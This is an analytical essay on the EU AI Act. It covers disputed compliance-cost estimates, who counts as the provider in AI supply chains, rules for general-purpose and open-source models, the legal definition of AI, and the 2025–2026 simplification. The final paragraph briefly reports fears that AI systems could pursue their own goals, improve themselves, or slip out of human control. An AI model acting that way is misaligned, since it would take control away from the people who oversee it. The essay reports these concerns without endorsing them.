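In 2022 the Italian consultancy Intellera recalculated the costs for a hypothetical AI provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues first applied the study's method to the company's entire revenue and got €3.98 million, or the work of about 71 full-time employees, more than its 50 developers. When they applied it to research and development spending instead, about 15% of revenue, the cost fell to €611,000. Finally they added up the software and working time that compliance would require, which came to €301,200 and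 fewer than three full-time employees. With help from EU-supported innovation hubs and testing facilities, the cost would be €229,444.

The first result is slightly unfair to the study, which defined its 17% as a share of development cost. But the study's totals for the whole economy treat all AI spending as development cost, and Intellera's example shows how much that can matter. If development were 15% of spending across the market, the cost of the five requirements would fall by 85%. There is no evidence that 15% is typical, and Pellegrino and colleagues called for research to test their model on real companies.

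For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, then held a workshop with 15 participants. Most of those consulted supported the Act's aims. Companies had trouble deciding whether their systems were high-risk, and complained of duplicated documentation and high compliance costs. Interview themes included companies avoiding high-risk products, sceptical investors and "calculated non-compliance", but also compliance as a competitive advantage.

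The interviews make Mueller's concern about abandoned projects more plausible, but they cannot show how common it is to abandon a project, because the researchers chose participants for their variety. The high-risk rules were also not yet in force, so participants were partly describing what they expected.

### What a 2021 estimate could not cover

The proposal added a risk management system to the five requirements that the study had costed, and the final law also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The study's largest gap concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them, but the final law requires their developers to document the models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

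The study's unit of €170,000 does not suit this market. A model that cost €100 million to develop would count as 588 units, with compliance costs of €17 million, a figure unrelated to what the Act requires of its developer. A company that spent €5,000 adapting the model to sort CVs would have compliance costs of only €860, although it might have to meet the full requirements for a high-risk system.

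It can also be unclear who counts as the developer. In *The Executive Brief* (2025), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE describes a car company whose employees create more than 300 small applications a week on an internal AI platform. DIGITALEUROPE warns that each application using company data or altered prompts might count as a new model. That seems unlikely for altered prompts, which do not change the model, but lawyers may still have to check.

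### The figures in 2026

The 2021 numbers reappeared in March 2026, while EU legislators were negotiating the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the legislators to move machinery, medical devices and radio equipment out of the Act's direct requirements and leave any rules on AI to the existing laws on those products. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, argued for this in an article in *The Parliament Magazine*, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). The €31 billion appears only in the headline. The article also repeats the claims that compliance could take up to 40% of small firms' profits and reduce AI investment by 20%. It gives no source for any of these figures.

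Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. She cited the CEPS study for her minimum of €320,000, which is the study's maximum for a company of that size and already includes the first year's maintenance. The study's figure for later years is €71,400. The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and, according to her footnote, includes €300,000 in annual operating costs.

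Her figure also assumes that the company has no QMS, but the article is about manufacturers already subject to strict product rules, many of which have one. For a company of 50 with a QMS, Renda and colleagues estimated €159,000 to €202,000. Without the full-time employee, whom they considered part of such a company's normal costs, the estimate falls to about €97,000 to €140,000. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), an open letter from industry groups, correctly gave the amount as "up to €319,000" but, like Mueller, wrongly attributed it to the Commission's impact assessment.

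Bonefeld-Dahl also put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, citing the 2025 brief. In the brief, DIGITALEUROPE cites the CEPS study and presents the €3.3 billion as part of the burden on Europe, assuming that the Act covers 10% of AI products. In the study, however, €3.3 billion is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, at 10% coverage. It is based on worldwide AI spending, including spending on systems never sold or used in the EU. The corresponding figure for the EU is €726 million, or €1.45 billion with certification.

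## What Renda and CEPS have argued about the Act since the study

Renda later wrote two papers on the AI Act with Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. The first, from September 2022, is about how to divide duties among the companies that build, sell and use an AI system. The second, from February 2023, is about the legal definition of AI. When both papers came out, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, were still amending the Commission's proposal. CEPS publishes such papers as their authors' personal views.

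### Who counts as the provider

The Commission's proposal assumed that every system would have a single provider, which supplied it to a "user" (called the "deployer" in the final Act). In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) argued that the market was more varied. They distinguished seven supply chains, up from three in the 2021 study. The table shows who would have been the provider in each under the proposal if the system was high-risk.

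| Arrangement | Example | Provider under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system for itself | Software that assigns tasks to a warehouse company's own staff | The company |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | Fraud detection built into a bank's software | The client |
| A developer sells access to a finished system | A facial recognition app | The developer |
| A vendor sells software that the customer trains on its own data | Software with which US colleges set tuition prices | Probably the vendor |
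| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning in use | A robotic arm | The vendor, unless the customer's data change the system substantially |
| A second developer retrains the first one's system | A general chatbot retrained on insurance information | The second developer, the first or both, depending on the purpose and the changes |
| A company combines several systems | Exam monitoring that analyses video, audio and typing | The company that combines them |

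When a contractor builds the system, the client is responsible for software it may not understand. Engler and Renda thought this could tempt developers to escape the Act's requirements by working as contractors instead of selling finished products. With the tuition software, neither the vendor nor the college can assess the complete system alone, because the vendor never sees the college's data and the college can barely examine the vendor's code.

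Under the proposal, a customer that made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system would take over the provider's duties. The provider would decide in its own conformity assessment which changes were substantial. Engler and Renda pointed out that this gave providers some control over when their duties passed to customers. A provider might use that control to reduce its legal exposure. It might also prefer to keep the duties, because having to do an assessment could put customers off.

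To decide who should carry which duty, Engler and Renda used the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. With AI there may be no single such party, because the developer doesn't know how a customer will use the model and the customer doesn't know how the model works. Engler and Renda therefore wanted providers that rely on someone else's model to receive enough information to assess their products and monitor them after sale. They left open whether the market would bring this about or regulators would have to require it.

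They also asked legislators to discourage high-risk uses of software like the tuition example, and to specify who the provider is in common arrangements. Finally, they supported a draft from two European Parliament committees that gave users more duties, requiring them to assign trained staff to oversee a high-risk system and to tell people that it was making decisions about them. They reasoned that an employer, for example, deals with job applicants directly, whereas the company that wrote the recruitment software usually does not.

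The 2024 Act contains much of this. Deployers must assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems. They must also tell people when a system listed as high-risk because of its use makes or assists decisions about them. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, or substantially modifies a high-risk system, becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access, which the 2021 proposal did not require. Component suppliers, who can include contractors, must agree in writing with the provider on the help they will give.

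However, the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and a customer that converts the system anyway must do without the provider's documentation. The Act also has no special rule for software that customers train themselves.

Some of the uncertainty that Engler and Renda wanted to remove remains. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from another Brussels think tank, says it is still essential to clarify when a company that modifies a system triggers new obligations and how far these extend. One of its concerns is that suppliers outside the high-risk areas may have to support their customers' compliance. The main argument against spreading duties along the chain is that it brings in companies like these, which the law's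 risk-based approach was meant to leave alone. But without the suppliers' help, the company with the legal duty may be unable to fulfil it.

According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Parliament officials provisionally agreed to strengthen suppliers' duties by extending the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and making breaches punishable. This was a position within the Parliament, not final law.

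### General-purpose models and the voluntary code

The 2022 paper gave special attention to general-purpose models, for which the Commission's proposal had no separate rules. Engler and Renda concluded that developers of these models would almost always escape the proposal's requirements, because it classified systems by their intended purpose and these models have no single purpose. All the duties would fall on the company that used the model in a high-risk product. Engler and Renda warned that this could lead developers to design their business around avoiding regulation.

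In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, proposed a much stricter approach. Developers of general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk product would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. They would also have to register their systems and declare that they conformed to the law. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt. So would developers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse. Since almost any general-purpose system could have some high-risk use, the authors expected the requirements to apply to nearly all of them.

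They objected that a developer cannot foresee every product that others will build with its model, and that a separate assessment for each foreseeable use might be impossible. A certificate for the model would also give little information about the safety of a particular product. They instead recommended "soft commitments", including a voluntary code of conduct in which developers would explain how to use their models in line with the principles of trustworthy AI. This resembles the "monitored self-regulation" that Renda's task force had preferred in 2019.

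Alongside the voluntary code, Engler and Renda suggested requiring developers to state which uses they had envisaged, and possibly which they considered unsafe. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggested requiring developers to work with their customers before and after a product went on sale. Open Future, a group that promotes open access to digital resources, published a summary, *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022), which mentions the voluntary code but not these requirements.

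The final Act took a middle course, imposing binding duties on developers of general-purpose models without requiring a conformity assessment for every possible use. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025. Developers must tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities, limits and intended tasks, which is close to what Engler and Renda had suggested. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks themselves, which goes further than their proposal.

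The Act also provides for a voluntary code, but its function differs from that of the code in the 2022 paper. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a straightforward way for developers to start complying with their obligations. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same obligations.

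The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, still called the final code a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but that only partly answers the complaint, since a developer that does not sign has to work out its own method of compliance. The purely voluntary alternative also has a weakness, because a company building recruitment software needs the developer's information to meet its own legal duties and would have no claim to it if the developer declined to take part.

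### Access to models and open source

Engler and Renda's first recommendation was to discourage companies from building high-risk products on models available only through an application programming interface (API). With an API, a company sends data to a model on the developer's servers and gets back the output, but it cannot inspect the model and can change it only in limited ways. Because the company pays according to the amount of data, it also has a reason to test less. Engler and Renda preferred developers to hand over the model itself, with detailed documentation, but they did not want to ban products that relied on an API.

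The final Act does not discourage API access. The recommendation would have been hard to follow, because many developers sell their most capable models only through an API. Handing over a model also makes misuse harder to stop. As the paper itself noted, a developer can cut off an abusive customer's API access, but not once the customer has a copy of the model.

The same difficulty affects the proposal on open-source models, which anyone can download. The proposal was to exempt the release of such models from the Act entirely and regulate only their use. The reason given was that legal uncertainty would otherwise deter researchers from publishing their work, and the public would lose the benefit of outside scrutiny. Under the French text, by contrast, putting a model online counted as placing it on the market.

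The final Act adopts the exemption in part. It covers free and open-source systems only if they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Developers of open general-purpose models need not supply the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most capable open models are not exempt from the documentation duties. Holding them to these duties is sensible, because regulating only users does little about a dangerous model that people can copy and use outside the law.

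In 2022 the authors had less reason to worry about this. They described general-purpose models as limited to a select number of tasks and preferred the term "multi-purpose". Their example of an unusually broad model was DeepMind's Gato, which could perform 604 tasks, and a developer could plausibly list the intended uses of such a system. ChatGPT came out two months after the paper, and a list of intended uses for its underlying models would be far less complete.

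### The definition of AI

Renda and Engler's second paper addressed a dispute between the EU institutions over how to define AI. The Commission had proposed a broad definition that included traditional rule-based software and statistical methods. The Council wanted to restrict it to systems that "infer" how to complete a task and operate with some autonomy, which mainly meant machine learning. The Parliament was leaning towards a broad definition similar to one used by the US standards agency NIST.

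Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, supported a broad definition of AI, mainly because simple programs can also do serious harm. Whether a program uses a neural network or a basic formula, a person it turns down for a loan cannot see how it reached the decision, and errors in that person's data can lead to a wrong result. They noted that racial and gender bias in computer programs had been documented since the 1970s.

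They also feared that a narrow definition would encourage companies to avoid regulation by choosing a less accurate method because it was unregulated, or by converting a machine learning model into step-by-step code. For example, a bank could train a model on past loans and then write out the result as a list of rules about income and debt. Products that mixed regulated and unregulated techniques would cause further disputes. A broad definition would also be easier to update, because the Commission could add new techniques to an annex without a full amendment of the law.

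Critics of the broad definition thought it would regulate trivial software. Renda and Engler replied that a system could meet the definition without being subject to the main requirements, which applied only to high-risk uses. They said the Commission had estimated that less than 10% of systems would be high-risk. The Commission's impact assessment had actually assumed 5% to 15%.

This reply works for most software but not for simple tools in high-risk areas, such as the school's Excel macro Barczentewicz and Mueller described in 2021. The annex of techniques, the other limit Renda and Engler mentioned, would not have excluded the macro either.

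They proposed combining the broad definition with a strong AI Office, a central EU body for AI. The office would work with regulators and experts from each sector to decide which techniques and applications were high-risk in a given context. It could then exclude the macro but include a more harmful rule-based system. It would also help adapt the requirements to each use, which they did not want to leave entirely to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. They acknowledged that the office would need more resources than the board the Commission had proposed, and that keeping the member states in agreement would take care.

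The proposal would have made the rules more precise. But companies would not have known whether the Act applied to them until the office had dealt with their sector, and officials would have settled questions of scope that legislators normally decide.

The legislators chose a definition closer to the Council's. It describes an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *What is AI?*. The wording also closely follows the OECD's definition, which Renda and Engler had suggested as a model, but the OECD added inference after their paper appeared. The EU did set up an AI Office, but its main enforcement powers concern general-purpose models, and it has no mandate to decide sector by sector which techniques are high-risk.

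The final wording may prevent the most obvious form of avoidance, because the Act is meant to exclude only software whose rules people wrote themselves, and the bank's loan rules came from a model trained on data. But the authors were right to expect disputes about what the definition includes. In *What are AI systems?* (2026), Meinel, Baum and colleagues applied the "infer" criterion to real examples and found it vague and ambiguous.

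The law firm Linklaters doubts that this matters much. Its *Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025) criticises the Commission's guidelines on the definition for leaving "plenty of grey", but argues that the technology in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That is probably true of a system that analyses video job interviews, but it is less clear for a simple scoring formula that decides who receives a public benefit. If officials wrote the formula themselves, it may fall outside the Act, even though it could do the same harm as a trained model.

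### Supervision, simplification and the 2026 commentary

Renda continued to work on supervision after the Act came into force. In May 2025 he gave a keynote speech at a UNESCO meeting for national AI supervisors on creating a network between them. Member states were by then preparing to enforce the Act, and businesses worried that they would do so differently. The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and small firms, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) of inconsistent enforcement across member states, overlapping transparency duties and duplicate assessments. A network of supervisors could make enforcement more consistent, but it would not remove the duplicate requirements.

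The Commission responded to complaints like these with a wider simplification programme. It aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, and a separate law on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The legislators agreed on the AI part in May 2026. They postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives providers more time to prepare but delays protection for job applicants.

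CEPS's published position on simplification is more general. Renda wrote in CEPS's annual report for 2025 that CEPS researchers had looked for ways to simplify EU legislation "without diluting its values or effectiveness". According to a 2025 CEPS commentary on financial regulation, simplification was necessary, but some of it might be "deregulation by stealth". According to another, EU regulation was not to blame for the disappointing results of the EU's trade talks with China and the United States.

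In September 2026 CEPS published a commentary on the dangers of the most capable models, *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*. It describes an increasingly divisive debate in which some people fear that AI will help create weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that AI systems will pursue their own goals and improve themselves. It also says that fears of losing control have grown with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Four years earlier, Engler and Renda had cautioned against excitement about the "imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence".
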